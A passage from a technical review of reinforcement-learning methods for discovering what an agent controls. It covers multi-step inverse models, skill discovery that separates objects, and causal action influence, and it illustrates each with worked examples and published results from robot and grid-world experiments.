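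One-step prediction can also confuse two states that the agent can tell apart and move between. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, illustrate this with a ring of six states. Imagine them as six numbered rooms, with one button for moving clockwise, one for moving anticlockwise, and (an addition to their example) one for staying put. Suppose the features give opposite rooms the same label:

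| Rooms | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | A |
| 2 and 5 | B |
| 3 and 6 | C |

A clockwise move always changes A to B, B to C or C to A. An anticlockwise move does the reverse, and staying put leaves the label unchanged. The inverse model can therefore always identify the button correctly from the labels before and after a step, even though the labels don't distinguish room 1 from room 4. Adding a forward model, as Ivashkov and colleagues do, wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the current label and the button also determine the next label.

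### Predicting the first of several actions

Lamb and colleagues' solution, AC-State, is to look further ahead. Their model sees the current image and the image k steps later, and it predicts only the first action in between. The loss is

L = −log p(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k),

where k varies at random between 1 and a maximum K. Among the encoders f that make this loss as small as possible, they choose the one with the fewest distinct labels. This limit matters because an encoder that copied the whole image would predict the action just as well.

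Three steps in the ring are enough to expose the mistake. Suppose the agent starts in room 1 and presses the three buttons equally often. It can reach room 4 only by moving three times in the same direction, so if it ends there, its first press can't have been "stay". Seven sequences of three presses return it to room 1, and three of them begin with "stay". Rooms 1 and 4 therefore give different evidence about the first press, and an encoder that merges them has a higher loss than one that separates them.

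Lamb and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, the encoder with the fewest labels recovers exactly the part of the state that the agent controls. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The world divides into a part that depends on the agent's actions and a part that changes by itself, and the two never affect each other.
- The controllable part has a finite number of states and changes without randomness.
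- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps.
- Each image contains enough information to identify the state.
- The policy that collects the data ignores the uncontrollable part and tries every action in every controllable state.

The result also assumes unlimited data and an encoder that truly minimizes the loss.

These conditions exclude many situations. The lamp with the distant switch fails the first two because its state depends partly on the token and partly on chance. An axe that permanently destroys a door fails the third. Lamb and colleagues say that finite states also make the approach infeasible for a robot that handles several objects, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. They note that empowerment methods such as Mohamed and Rezende's train similar predictors, but without the limit on labels or the condition on the policy.

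Where the conditions roughly held, the method worked very well. A real robot arm moved at random among nine positions for six hours in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. The table shows how accurately a separate network could read the arm's position from the learned features, and how much the learned transitions between positions differed from the true ones:

| Method | Position accuracy | Error in transitions |
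|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the image | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| Multi-step inverse model | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model ignored the television, but it merged the three positions in the middle row, just as the theory predicted.

The labels also helped the agent explore. In another test, it had to cover a maze of 68 states while eight other agents moved through their own mazes, and a third of all actions sent it back to the start. The agent chose rarely visited labels as goals and planned routes to them. It reached all 68 states within 25,000 steps, while versions with other kinds of features reached at most 25 states. As with Choi and colleagues' bonus, the learned features determined what to count, and a separate rule sent the agent to places with low counts.

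This recovers the controllable state as a whole, with one label for each possible arrangement, but it doesn't identify the separate objects. If an agent controls two blocks, the label changes when either block moves and doesn't show that there are two.

### Two gaps in the guarantee

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found that the guarantee fails in some worlds that satisfy its stated assumptions. For each pair of states, the proof needs a third state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps. Otherwise, predicting the first action doesn't force the encoder to separate the pair. Levine and colleagues call the smallest such number of steps the witness distance, and it can be larger than D.

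Their example amounts to a junction with two loops. Going left leads through rooms b and c and back to the junction, which takes three steps. Going right leads through room d and back, which takes two. Outside the junction, both buttons do the same thing. The agent can get from anywhere to anywhere within three steps, so D is 3. Starting from the junction, it can be in c after two steps and in d after one or three, and four is the first number of steps after which it could be in either. A model that looks at most three steps ahead can therefore give c and d the same label without losing accuracy. Looking four steps ahead solves this example. In general, Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are enough when the witness distance is finite, which is 21 steps for D = 3 and 210 for D = 10.

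Sometimes no number of steps is enough to stop the encoder from merging different rooms. If both loops take three steps, an agent starting at the junction can be in the first room of a loop only after 1, 4, 7 and so on steps, and in the second only after 2, 5, 8 and so on. No starting state leads to both rooms in the same number of steps, so the encoder can give them the same label. That label then doesn't determine whether the agent's next step keeps it under the same label or returns it to the junction.

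Levine and colleagues' fix, ACDF, adds a second loss for predicting the next label from the current label and action. The merged rooms make that prediction uncertain, so the encoder has to separate them. Some harmless merging remains. In the ring of six rooms without the "stay" button, every action moves the agent between odd and even rooms, so the starting room and the number of steps alone determine which of two opposite rooms it is in. The encoder can therefore treat that difference as a clock outside the agent's control.

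In image-based mazes, both methods learned a usable encoder in all 20 runs of the ordinary version. In a version where the agent's position followed a repeating cycle, AC-State succeeded in 1 run of 20 and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues admit that these failures are "edge cases". If the agent can stay in place in even one state, AC-State should succeed with the original limit of D steps. The repair also reduced the data needed to learn the encoder in some worlds where it wasn't necessary.

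Work from 2026 still uses both short and long horizons. *EnvRL* (2026) trains agents to predict both the action between two consecutive states and the next state. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) trains a model to recover the whole sequence of actions from the first and last states, the same task Mohamed and Rezende gave their decoder in 2015. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses action prediction to divide the features into controllable and uncontrollable parts.

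The most direct successor in Atari games is Wayfarer, from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), which builds on multi-step inverse features. It looks for features that change slowly as the agent moves around, because a large change in one often means the agent has reached a part of the game that is hard to get to. For each such feature, the agent learns one skill that increases it and another that decreases it. A timer also changes slowly, so without the inverse model the agent could earn a reward for doing nothing while the timer ran down.

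Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, Wayfarer achieved the best results so far on ten difficult Atari games, with some of the largest gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The part of the agent that pursues the game's own reward has a separate image network, so it can still use the timer and other things the agent can't control when they matter for the score.

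## Learning to control one thing at a time

Lamb and colleagues' labels don't separate the objects an agent controls from one another. Another approach is to learn several behaviours and try to make each change something different.

### Skills that leave objects alone

Skill discovery starts with a random code, z. The policy receives the code and acts for a while, and a second network, the discriminator, guesses the code from the state s that results. The agent's reward is

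r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code and p is the probability with which the program drew it. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, for the same reason as Mohamed and Rezende's bound for action sequences. As Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) explain in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, *Variational Intrinsic Control* paid this kind of reward only at the end of each skill. The best-known later version is DIAYN, from *Diversity Is All You Need* by Eysenbach and colleagues (2018).

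The number of codes limits the reward. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) points out that with N equally likely codes and a perfect discriminator, the reward is log N. An agent can often reach this limit just by moving its own body.

In the corridor from the box example, the agent starts in cell 0, next to a pushable box in cell 1, and has three steps to act. If there are four codes, the agent can use them to end in cells 0, −1, −2 and −3. The discriminator then identifies every code, and the agent earns the full 2 bits without touching the box. With ten codes, the agent would have to push the box to earn the full 3.32 bits, because each code needs its own outcome and only ten outcomes are possible. But few environments are as cramped as this corridor. In an open grid, the agent can reach 61 cells within five steps, so it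 could use 61 codes and still ignore the box.

This also happens in practice. In *SkiLD*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained DIAYN for 10 million steps in a grid world with a car, a rag, a sink, a bucket and soap. When they ran its skills at random, the agent moved in every episode but moved the rag in only 9% of them.

The skills may not move the body very far. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) argues that slight differences between states are enough to maximise mutual information. If the sensors are exact, four positions a millimetre apart identify the code as well as the four corners of a room do. Its method therefore rewards skills for travelling further, but rewarding distance alone gives an agent little reason to move a box instead of itself.

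Levy and colleagues attribute the problem less to mutual information than to how earlier methods estimated it. The discriminator learns from the current skills, so it can badly underrate new ones. Suppose it has never seen the box move and gives all four codes equal probability whenever the box is out of place. A new set of skills that pushes the box into four different arrangements would carry 2 bits of mutual information but would at first earn no reward. Levy and colleagues' discriminator also receives the parameters of the policy it is evaluating, and their agents learned significantly more skills than those of leading methods. A larger set of skills gives an agent more reason to use the box, but a single code can still move several things at once.

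### Changing one feature at a time

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, addressed this by learning features and policies in pairs. Each policy should change its own feature and leave the others alone. Their measure of success is selectivity:

sel(s, a, k) = average of |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)|.

Here fₖ is the feature paired with policy k, and the average is over the states s′ that action a can produce. Selectivity is 1 if only feature k changes and 0 if feature k stays the same while others change.

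The features come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Training minimises

reconstruction error − λ Σₖ Σₐ πₖ(a | s) log sel(s, a, k),

where πₖ(a | s) is the probability that policy k chooses action a, and λ sets the importance of selectivity. The policies learn to choose selective actions while the features change to make those actions more selective.

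The token on the example screen shows why this helps. An autoencoder could describe the token's position by its coordinates x and y, or by x + y and x − y. Both pairs contain the same information, so both allow perfect reconstruction. Pressing "right" changes only x in the first pair, which gives a selectivity of 1, but changes both numbers in the second pair equally, which gives 1/2. Selectivity therefore favours x and y, though it would favour the other pair if the keys moved the token diagonally.

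In the first test, four actions moved a small square around a grid. Bengio and colleagues used a version of selectivity that rewards a policy for increasing its feature, not just for changing it. Two of the four learned features followed the square's horizontal position and two followed its vertical position, and each policy learned to move in one direction. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the images well but didn't separate the two coordinates. In a second test, the agent could also change the square's colour and had two identical "down" actions. The method again found separate features, and the policy for moving down could use either action.

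A longer paper, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), reports that the method still recovered the position when up to half of the actions failed or were replaced by random ones. It also describes a test with two handwritten digits, each with its own four actions. Each of the four coordinates had at least one feature that followed it almost linearly. This worked without the reconstruction error, so selectivity alone was enough to find the features.

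This method is one of the few that learned directly from pixels what to separate. But the number of features was fixed, and each digit had its own controls. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a numbered feature has no clear meaning when the number and types of objects vary from scene to scene.

### When one object moves another

Selectivity underrates control when the agent can move one object only by moving another. When the agent in the corridor pushes the box, its own position and the box's position both change by one cell, so the selectivity of the box feature is 1/2. If the agent has to push a heavy object with a tool, the agent, tool and object all move together, and the selectivity falls to 1/3. The objective therefore gives a low score to the only way of controlling the heavy object.

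In the corridor, the method could avoid this problem by switching its features to the box's position and the gap between the agent and the box. Walking changes only the gap, and pushing changes only the box's position, so both features have a selectivity of 1. But neither feature gives the agent's own position, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee one feature for each object.

Selectivity also measures change over only one step. When the agent is three cells from the box, no single action can change the box, so the policy for the box is not rewarded for approaching it. *Independently Controllable Factors* also tested a version that generates a variety of features instead of using a fixed list. In simple games from a set called MazeBase, this version found four factors, all directions in which the agent could move. The paper acknowledges that the method can separate only what the agent controls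 directly.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, used a different signal. Their method compares what happens after an action with what happens if the agent does nothing:

log [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, no action)].

Anything the action doesn't affect, such as the randomly blinking lamp, cancels out, so the result depends only on what the action changed. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this can recover the separate variables if, among other conditions, each action affects at most one variable at a time.

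A taxi carrying a passenger breaks that condition, because driving moves both the taxi and the passenger. In image-based tests with a taxi, the method still separated the variables better than the three alternatives it was compared with. It had more difficulty in a world with a key and a locked door, where the average match between learned and true variables was 0.57 (1 would be perfect). Part of the shortfall was to be expected, since the agent couldn't move the door.

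The evidence that the comparison with doing nothing helps is fairly weak in that world. Removing it lowered the match only from 0.57 to 0.51, and the standard deviation between runs of the reduced version was 0.08. Removing the part of training that predicts the next state lowered the match to 0.20. The program learned its variables from images, although the designers set how many there would be.

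### Giving each variable its own part of the code

Several later methods start from a list of state variables and learn skills for each one. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car whose speed, steering and headlights all change with a single skill code. A driver who wanted to switch on the headlights would then have trouble keeping the car on course. Their method, DUSDi, divides the code into one component for each state variable and maximises

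Σᵢ [I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ)].

Sᵢ is the state variable that belongs to code component Zᵢ, and S₋ᵢ is all the other variables together. The first term rewards a component for determining its own variable, and the second penalises it for affecting anything else. Each component has a pair of discriminators that estimate the two terms.

The weight λ has to be below 1 so that the agent is still rewarded for moving objects with tools. Suppose one component determines which of four places an object ends up in, and the tool always ends up beside the object. The component then carries 2 bits of information about the object and 2 bits about the tool. With λ = 1, these would cancel, and the agent would get no reward for moving the object. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the agent still gets a reward of 1.8 bits. This addresses the weakness of selectivity, although the agent still has to discover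 how to use the tool.

Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that used the same divided code but maximised information about the state as a whole. One score measures separation, meaning how far each component affects only one variable. Another measures how informative the code is about the state. Both have a maximum of 1:

| Environment | Separation: DUSDi | Separation: DIAYN | Informativeness: DUSDi | Informativeness: DIAYN |
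|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that collects ammunition and shoots targets | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Ten agents and ten stations | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| Simulated household robot | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The DIAYN codes were nearly as informative, but almost every component affected everything. This is strong evidence that maximising information doesn't separate objects, even when the code has a component for each one.

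A second policy then learned new tasks by choosing among the skills. DUSDi did much better than earlier methods when a task required controlling several things at once. It did about as well as those methods with a simulated walking robot, where the tasks mostly involved moving the whole body.

DUSDi has to be given the list of variables, which the environment supplied in most tests. In one test with images, a separately trained network first divided the picture into objects, and DUSDi then did about as well as it had with the true variables. Hu and colleagues also left measurements of the robot's own body out of the mutual information for every skill-discovery method they tested, to encourage more meaningful exploration. This is a direct way to stop an agent from using its codes for body movements, but a person has to specify what counts as the body.

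Later methods have kept the idea of separate components but changed the reward. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, reward each variable for moving in the direction set by its part of the code:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ [φᵢ(sᵢ′) − φᵢ(sᵢ)] · zᵢ.

Here φᵢ turns variable i into a short list of numbers, zᵢ is the matching part of the code, and the weight wᵢ is larger when the change in that variable was unexpected. For example, if an object has hardly ever moved, the first push that moves it gets a large weight. As the agent gets better at moving the object, the weight falls and the agent can shift its attention to something harder.

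SUSD has no penalty for side effects, so it doesn't require the agent to control each variable independently. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah report that it significantly outperformed earlier methods in complex environments with several variables. They assume direct access to the state and divide it into variables in advance.

Two papers from 2025 also describe skills that target particular variables. *Focused Skill Discovery* reports that such skills covered three times as much of the state space and avoided unwanted side effects in later tasks. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, the user divides a four-legged robot's state into parts, and each part has its own skill code and type of reward. The robot learned the skills in simulation and then used them on real hardware. Choosing the parts by hand is reasonable for a robot whose body is known in advance, but it doesn't explain how an agent could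 find them itself.

### Rewarding interactions

Learning to control each object separately may not be enough. A robot could learn to move a hammer and a nail without ever hitting the nail with the hammer. SkiLD, a method from Wang and colleagues, therefore rewards interactions between objects.

To decide whether object j affected object i, the program compares two predictions of what happened to i:

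p(next state of i | everything) / p(next state of i | everything except j).

Suppose a rag gets wet, and the model gave this a probability of 0.9 with the sink as an input but only 0.1 without it. The ratio of the two probabilities is 9, so the sink probably affected the rag. If the ratio is above a threshold, the program records an interaction. Causal action influence instead measures how much the agent's next action can affect one object.

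The interactions in a single step form a table of yes-or-no entries. The world with the car has six things, counting the agent, and each may depend on any of the six or on the action. That gives 42 entries and about 4.4 trillion possible tables, most of which can never happen. SkiLD therefore chooses its targets from tables it has already seen. One policy selects a target and earns a larger bonus for rare ones. Another policy tries to produce the target and earns nothing if it fails. When it succeeds, a DIAYN-style reward encourages it to reach the target in different ways.

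The table below shows how often various interactions happened at least once in an episode with randomly chosen skills. It includes CSD, an earlier method that favours changes the agent finds hard to make:

| Interaction | DIAYN | CSD | SkiLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the rag | 9.0% | 32.4% | 92.5% |
| Agent moves the soap | 0.9% | 13.7% | 76.1% |
| Agent operates the sink | 2.5% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
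| Sink soaks the rag | 0.0% | 0.4% | 25.5% |
| Rag cleans the car | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The last two rows matter most because they involve using one object on another. The skills also helped with later tasks, and SkiLD did best on nine of the ten. It was the only method that ever succeeded on the two hardest, cleaning a dirty rag and cutting a peach with a knife, though it was far from mastering them.

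These results support rewarding interactions directly instead of relying on varied skills to produce them. But SkiLD also received a list of the objects and their properties, so it learned which objects affected one another without having to learn how to divide the world into objects.

### Learning to use the tool first

Even with a list of objects, an agent has to decide which one to practise with. In *Control What You Can*, Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that could move a heavy object only with a tool. It had to learn to move itself, then fetch the tool, then use the tool on the object.

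The designers divided the state into groups of coordinates, such as the agent's position and the tool's position. The agent had no information about what each group meant or which groups it could control. For each group, it practised reaching random goals, such as moving the tool to a particular spot.

The program chose what to practise mainly by learning progress, the change in a task's success rate between attempts. At first there was no progress to measure, so the program also used surprise, an unusually large error in predicting a group's next values. When the agent accidentally bumped into the tool, the tool's unexpected movement marked it as worth practising with and the point of contact as a good place to begin.

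A second part of the program learned the order of tasks by recording how quickly the agent completed each task after each possible preceding task. Suppose an attempt can last 1,600 steps, and moving the heavy object takes 400 steps after fetching the tool. That order scores 1 − 400/1,600, or 0.75. If the agent always fails without the tool, going straight to the object scores 0. The program can then plan backwards from the heavy object to the tool, and from the tool to the agent's own movement. A small network learned where each earlier task should end, and about ten examples seemed to be enough to learn such a relationship.

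Blaes and colleagues tested this in a large simulated arena that also contained an object that moved at random and one that responded in only half of the attempts. The best possible average success rate was therefore 70%, with full success for the agent, the tool and the heavy object, half for the unreliable object and none for the random one. The agent gained control of the heavy object after about 3.5 million steps, once it was competent with the tool, and by 10 million steps it controlled everything it could. Four comparison methods, two of them with curiosity rewards, learned only to move the agent.

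Without the surprise signal, the agent also learned only to move itself, because it had too few useful examples of where to meet the tool. Choosing tasks at random instead of by learning progress slowed learning but mattered less.

Once the agent had mastered everything else, learning progress led it to spend most of its time on the unreliable object. The program measured the success rate over the last ten attempts and counted any rise or fall as progress. If attempts succeed half the time, the newest result differs from the one it replaces half the time, and each difference changes the success rate by 0.1. Measured progress therefore keeps averaging 0.05 per attempt, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. The random object didn't cause this problem because the agent's success rate with it stayed at zero.

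In another simulation, a robot arm had to use a hook to move a box it couldn't reach. An ordinary method for learning to reach goals also solved this task almost perfectly, but took longer. The objects were close together, so the arm often moved them by accident. Planning the order of tasks therefore seems most useful when such accidents are rare.

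## Measuring influence on each object in robot tasks

When a robot arm knocks a box by accident, a different action could have avoided it. A moment earlier, when the arm was still out of reach, no action would have affected the box. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this difference into a number that an agent can compute for a chosen object at every step. They wanted agents to seek out moments when their actions can affect an object and to learn more from those moments.

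### A causal graph for a single step

Seitzer and colleagues describe one time step with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The arrows run from the agent's action and the current state of each object to the next state of each object. A graph that covers every situation needs nearly every possible arrow. For example, a gripper can sometimes push a block, so the graph needs an arrow from the action to the block, even if the gripper and block are usually far apart.

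In any particular situation, most of these arrows disappear. If the gripper is out of reach, the block will do the same thing whatever the agent does, so the action has no arrow to the block. The agent is in control of an object in a given state if the arrow from the action to that object remains. To measure this, Seitzer and colleagues use causal action influence, the mutual information between the agent's next action and the next state of one object, given the current state:

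Cⱼ(s) = I(Sⱼ′; A | S = s).

Here s is the full current state, A is the action and Sⱼ′ is the next state of object j. The value is zero if the action makes no difference to the object and positive if it does. The probabilities of the actions change the size of a positive value, but they can't make it zero as long as every action has a nonzero probability. Seitzer and colleagues therefore compute influence as if the agent acted at random, whatever its policy.

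Suppose a gripper can move left, right, forward or back, and chooses each direction equally often:

| Situation | What the block does next | Influence on the block |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper out of reach | Stays put under all four actions | 0 bits |
| Gripper touching the block's left side | Moves under "right" and otherwise stays put | 0.81 bits |
| Gripper holding the block | Moves with the gripper, in four possible directions | 2 bits |

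In the second situation, the block has a 1/4 chance of moving, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it moves, and knowing the action removes all of it. If the gripper pushed half the time, the figure would rise to 1 bit, which is the one-step object empowerment and therefore the upper limit.

The measure describes the situation, not the action the agent chose. A gripper that touched the block and then moved away still had influence, because another action would have pushed the block. Seitzer and colleagues admit that this can seem counterintuitive. They considered comparing each action with what would have happened without it, much as Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues later did, but not every agent has an action that does nothing.

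### Estimating influence with a forward model

In a robot task, positions and actions are continuous, so the agent never sees exactly the same state twice and can't count outcomes. Seitzer and colleagues instead trained a forward model that predicts the object's next position as a bell-shaped distribution. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Draw K actions at random.
2. Predict the object's next position under each one.
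3. Average the K predictions. The average shows what to expect without knowing the action.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and the average, and take the mean of the K results.

As a formula, with pᵢ for the prediction under action i,

Ĉⱼ(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ (1/K) Σₖ pₖ).

We can check this on the gripper that touches the block, using each of the four actions once. For "right", the predicted probability that the block moves is 1, while the average prediction is 1/4, so the divergence is 2 bits. For each of the other actions, it is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The mean is 0.81 bits, as before.

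The average of many bell-shaped predictions can have several peaks. This avoids the problem Belikov described, where a single bell-shaped prediction is centred between the real possibilities. In principle, an object that moves at random also causes no problem, because the predictions for it are wide but the same under every action, so the divergence is zero.

### Checking the estimates

Seitzer and colleagues tested causal action influence in two simulations. In the first, the agent moves along a line and must hit an object so that it slides to a target. In the second, a robot arm with a gripper picks up an object and moves it to a target. They compared the measure with three other scores: the uncertainty of the object's next position, a transformer network's attention to the action when predicting that position, and a contact signal from the simulator.

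The table gives two results for each test. The ranking score is the probability that a step with influence gets a higher value than a step without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is the fraction of the steps a method picks out that have influence, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

| Method | Sliding object: ranking | Sliding object: precision | Robot arm: ranking | Robot arm: precision |
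|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Transformer attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Contact signal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The contact signal does worse partly because an arm can influence an object it isn't touching, if one of its possible actions would hit the object within the step.

The ground-truth labels for the arm are approximate. Seitzer and colleagues recorded how far the gripper could move in one step from 133,000 starting positions, and labeled the object controllable if it was within that range or if contact followed. By this standard, the arm had influence in 45% of the test steps, which came from an agent learning the task. When the arm moved at random, it had influence in only 3.3% of steps, and detection was less accurate.

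One recorded episode shows a typical mistake. The gripper briefly touched the object and then hovered beside it. The estimated influence was close to zero, although according to the labels the gripper could still have moved the object. Such mistakes matter for exploration because an agent that has just lost contact is in a good position to try again.

### Rewarding influence

In the next experiment, the arm's only reward at each step was its estimated influence on the object. After about 2,000 episodes of 50 steps each, the arm had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air.

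The block example helps explain why. Touching a block gives 0.81 bits and holding it gives 2 bits, so an agent rewarded for influence has a reason to go beyond touching. In a run that Seitzer and colleagues analysed in more detail, estimated influence was highest after the arm had learned to lift the object. Lifting is more useful than stopping beside a box, as the early grid-world agents did. But an arm that already holds the object can keep collecting the reward without doing anything further with it.

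Seitzer and colleagues then added influence to the reward for moving the object to a target:

r(s) = r_task(s) + λ C_object(s).

The task reward distinguished only success from failure. The base learner already used hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the object's final position as if it had been the goal. With a suitable weight λ on the bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate about four times faster than with the base learner alone. When the weight was too large, the arm learned to pursue influence more than the task.

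They used influence in two other ways. The first was to choose exploratory actions, which the base learner took 30% of the time, for their predicted effect on the object. This made learning about twice as fast as choosing them at random. In the example with the block, this rule would pick "right", which has the largest divergence, 2 bits. The second was to replay past episodes more often if the arm had more influence in them. All three uses of influence together brought the success rate to 95% within 3,000 episodes.

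This is strong evidence that influence is a good learning signal for the arm, but some of the benefit may come from knowing which object matters. Seitzer and colleagues also tested a curiosity bonus that rewards states where several learned models disagree, and it worked best when they restricted it to the object's position. They call it a viable alternative, although it did not match the versions that used influence.

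### Before the first contact

The reward is zero everywhere except near the object, so it can't guide the arm until the arm has reached the object by chance. This happened fairly often in the training runs. For the run without a task reward, the arm first made 100 episodes of random movements, which would include about 165 steps with influence at a rate of 3.3%. In a larger room, or with the object behind a door, random movements might produce no such steps.

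The estimate also depends on a learned model. If the object has never moved in the agent's experience, the model will predict that it stays still whatever the agent does, so the estimated influence will be zero even when the gripper touches the object. The agent has to move the object a few times before the measure can detect any influence.

*ContactExplorer* (2026) rewards a robot hand for new combinations of fingers and the parts of an object they touch. It notes that rewarding new distances between the hand and the object instead may not lead the hand to touch anything.

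Causal action influence also measures influence only one step ahead. An arm that reaches for a stick has no influence on a distant block at that moment, even if the stick will soon let it move the block. Object empowerment over several steps would include this effect, but it is much harder to compute. Seitzer and colleagues suggest measuring influence between objects to help detect such indirect effects.

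Seitzer and colleagues chose the object for the agent to influence, and the simulator supplied its position. They assume that the agent can observe the whole state and that the state is already divided into objects. Methods that assign skills to separate objects usually assume this too. Causal action influence can therefore show when an agent controls a known object, but it can't find the object in an image.

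### A legged robot pushing a box

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied causal action influence to a four-legged robot that pushes objects with its body. One policy chooses how fast the robot should move and turn, five times a second. A second policy, already trained to walk, converts these commands into joint movements. Only the first policy learns from influence, so influence is measured for changes of velocity over steps of 0.2 seconds rather than for tiny movements of one joint.

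The robot earns a task reward only when the object is close to its target. It also receives a bonus for influence on the object and a small penalty for abrupt changes in commands.

To estimate influence early in training, Yuan and colleagues gave the forward model a simple rule. If the robot is close to the object and moving towards it, the rule predicts

next position = current position + Δt (v · u) u.

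Here v is the robot's velocity, u is the unit vector pointing from the robot to the object, and Δt is the length of a step. If the robot moves straight at the object at half a metre per second, the rule predicts that the object will move 10 centimetres. If the robot moves at 60 degrees to that direction, the rule predicts 5 centimetres. If the robot is too far away or moving in another direction, the rule predicts that the object won't move. A neural network then learns to correct the rule for friction, collisions with walls and other effects.

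This rule largely solves the first-contact problem. The estimated influence becomes positive when the robot comes close to the object, even if it has never touched the object. But this happens because the designers specified in advance that the robot can push the object.

Yuan and colleagues compared the full method with several alternatives in three simulated tasks:

| Method | Open floor | One wall | Several walls |
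|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, with the rule and learned corrections | Among the best | Best final success | Best final success |
| Random network distillation on the object's state | Among the best | Notable success, but lower | Notable success, but lower |
| Reward for being close to the object | Among the best | Little success | Little success |
| Influence, with a fully learned model | Some success | Little success | Little success |
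| Random network distillation on the whole state | No useful behaviour | No useful behaviour | No useful behaviour |

A version that used only the hand-written rule also failed when there were walls, so the learned corrections mattered too. Yuan and colleagues think the fully learned version did poorly because learning an accurate model from scratch takes too much data and time.

In the second and last rows of the table, the same kind of novelty bonus was useless when applied to the whole state but fairly successful when applied to the object alone. Telling the robot which object to focus on therefore explains much of the success, although influence still gave better results around walls.

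In another simulation, the robot pushed a cart with two ordinary wheels and two swivel wheels. The method reached about 90% success without any change to the rule, roughly matching the best alternative. Yuan and colleagues also reused the corrections learned in the one-wall task when they began moving the target, and the robot learned much faster than when it started with new corrections.

The trained policies then controlled a real Unitree Go2 robot, which pushed a 5.5-kilogram box to a target and around an obstacle without further training. The transfer from simulation to hardware is impressive, but external cameras tracked the robot, the box and the obstacle, so the robot did not have to find the box itself.

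### Learning which variables depend on the action

Causal action influence describes one situation at a time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, instead tried to learn the graph that covers all situations. Their method, CDL, divides the state variables into three groups:

- Controllable variables, which the action affects directly or through other variables.
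- Variables that the agent can't change but that affect what it can do, such as the position of an obstacle.
- Variables that do neither, such as the time on a clock.

Effects can take several steps to pass through the graph. On the example screen, the keys affect the token, and the token affects the lamp by reaching the distant switch. The lamp therefore counts as controllable, although it would usually fall outside a contingent region.

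CDL tests whether one variable affects another using a ratio that compares predictions of the second variable made with and without the first as an input. It averages the logarithm of this ratio over the recorded steps and draws an arrow from the first variable to the second if the average is above a threshold. SkiLD later applied the same ratio to single steps. When the first variable is the action, CDL's test measures causal action influence averaged over the recorded steps, but with the actions the agent took instead of uniformly random ones.

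Averaging makes rare influence hard to detect. Suppose the gripper touches the block in one step out of a thousand and has 0.81 bits of influence whenever it does. The average is about 0.0008 bits, below the threshold of 0.002 Wang and colleagues used when training on their robot task, so CDL would treat the block as something the agent can't affect.

The robot task contained a gripper, a movable block, a fixed block, a block that moved at random and three moving markers that nothing could touch. CDL found all the controllable variables and was right about whether an arrow existed in 90.2% of the 552 possible cases. Of the arrows it drew, 98% were right, but it found only 61% of the true ones. These figures imply that about 135 arrows were real, so even a graph with no arrows would have been about 75% accurate. Most of the arrows CDL missed involved the fixed block and the randomly moving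 one, which the gripper seldom ran into.

For these evaluations, Wang and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best match to the true graph, but an agent in a new environment has no such graph to compare with.

### Adding empowerment to the loop

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built on this approach. They argued that an agent with a causal graph could explore more effectively, and that the data it gathered could improve the graph. Their method, Empowerment through Causal Learning, has three stages:

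1. A separate policy collects data. From these data, the program learns a forward model, a graph and a predictor of the task's reward.
2. An exploration policy seeks empowerment under the graph, and the program uses the new data to improve the graph and the reward predictor. These two processes alternate, while the forward model stays fixed.
3. The agent plans how to do the task by testing possible action sequences in the model. It also receives a curiosity reward for reaching states where the graph leaves out something the full model can predict.

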